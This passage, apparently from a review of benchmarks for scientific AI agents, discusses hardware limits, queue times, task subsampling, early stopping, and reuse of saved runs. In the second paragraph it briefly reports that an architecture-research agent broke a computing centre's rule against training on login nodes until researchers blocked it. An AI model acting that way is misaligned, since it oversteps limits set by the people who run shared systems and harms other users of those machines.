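Hardware also restricts the tests. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), agents speed up code on a cluster with particular AMD processors, and the experiments on graphics processors need AMD hardware. Every job has to finish within 23 hours, and the team separately grades how some programs scale across several machines. AutoMat gives each attempt one machine. Neither set-up could run a simulation that needs hundreds of machines for a week, although an agent's mistakes would be most expensive in such simulations.

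Most scientists have to share a large machine. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a study of an agent that designs neural networks, found that waiting in the queue was often the longest part of each experiment. MDGYM's time limits would be unfair on a shared cluster unless the clock stopped while a job waited. *Diamond Agent* (2026) reports that some computing centres also restrict agents on login nodes, the shared machines from which people submit jobs. The centres have some reason to be careful, since the network-designing agent broke a rule against training on login nodes before the researchers blocked it from doing so.

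### Making the money go further

The simplest way to save money is to use fewer tasks. Using a random 20 of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science would cut the model bill by 71%, but the standard error for a model scoring 30% could rise from 5.5 to 10 points. Choosing the tasks carefully should work better than choosing them at random. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared 13 selection methods that don't need results from earlier agents on ten agent benchmarks, and suggests that testers can reduce costs. Using fewer tasks is riskier for a science benchmark with only eight or nine tasks in some fields, since a small subset may leave out most of a field.

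Testers can also stop a run early when its outcome seems clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains a program on records of earlier runs to predict whether an agent will succeed, and halts the run once the prediction is confident enough. On three agent benchmarks, this substantially reduced steps and tokens while largely preserving success rates and rankings. Silent errors remain a problem, because a simulation with the wrong charges may look normal throughout, and a predictor trained mostly on software tasks could well mark it as a success before anyone compares its answer with the reference value. Early stopping seems safer for runs that are clearly failing, though it can still miss a late recovery.

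Testers give up less by reusing old runs. Terminal-Bench keeps a version number for each task, so testers can regrade saved attempts when they repair a grader and rerun only the tasks that have changed. Regrading would be enough if a tolerance was too strict, but not if the instructions were wrong, because the agent might have acted differently with the right ones. Old attempts also become a poor guide once a company updates the model or its harness. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that researchers usually calibrate cheaper testing methods on many different models, whereas a developer often needs to compare successive versions of one agent.

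*SimulCost* saves the output of each simulation and reuses it when another model chooses the same settings. A reused simulation still counts in full toward the model's score, because the researchers count operations. This lets agents choose their own settings, unlike giving them all a precomputed result. Reuse saves little when agents write long input files with many settings, since two agents will rarely write the same one.

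Shared infrastructure could help testers who lack a cluster. The system in *Diamond Agent* lets one agent submit and monitor jobs on several supercomputers without staying on a login node. A public facility could offer benchmark teams a similar system, with licensed software already installed where the licence allows it. The teams would give up some control, because machines differ in speed and the facility would allocate computing time. Benchmarks would also compete with research for that time. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) found that agents were already a significant workload on one production cluster, where they worked faster than people and relied more on trial and error.
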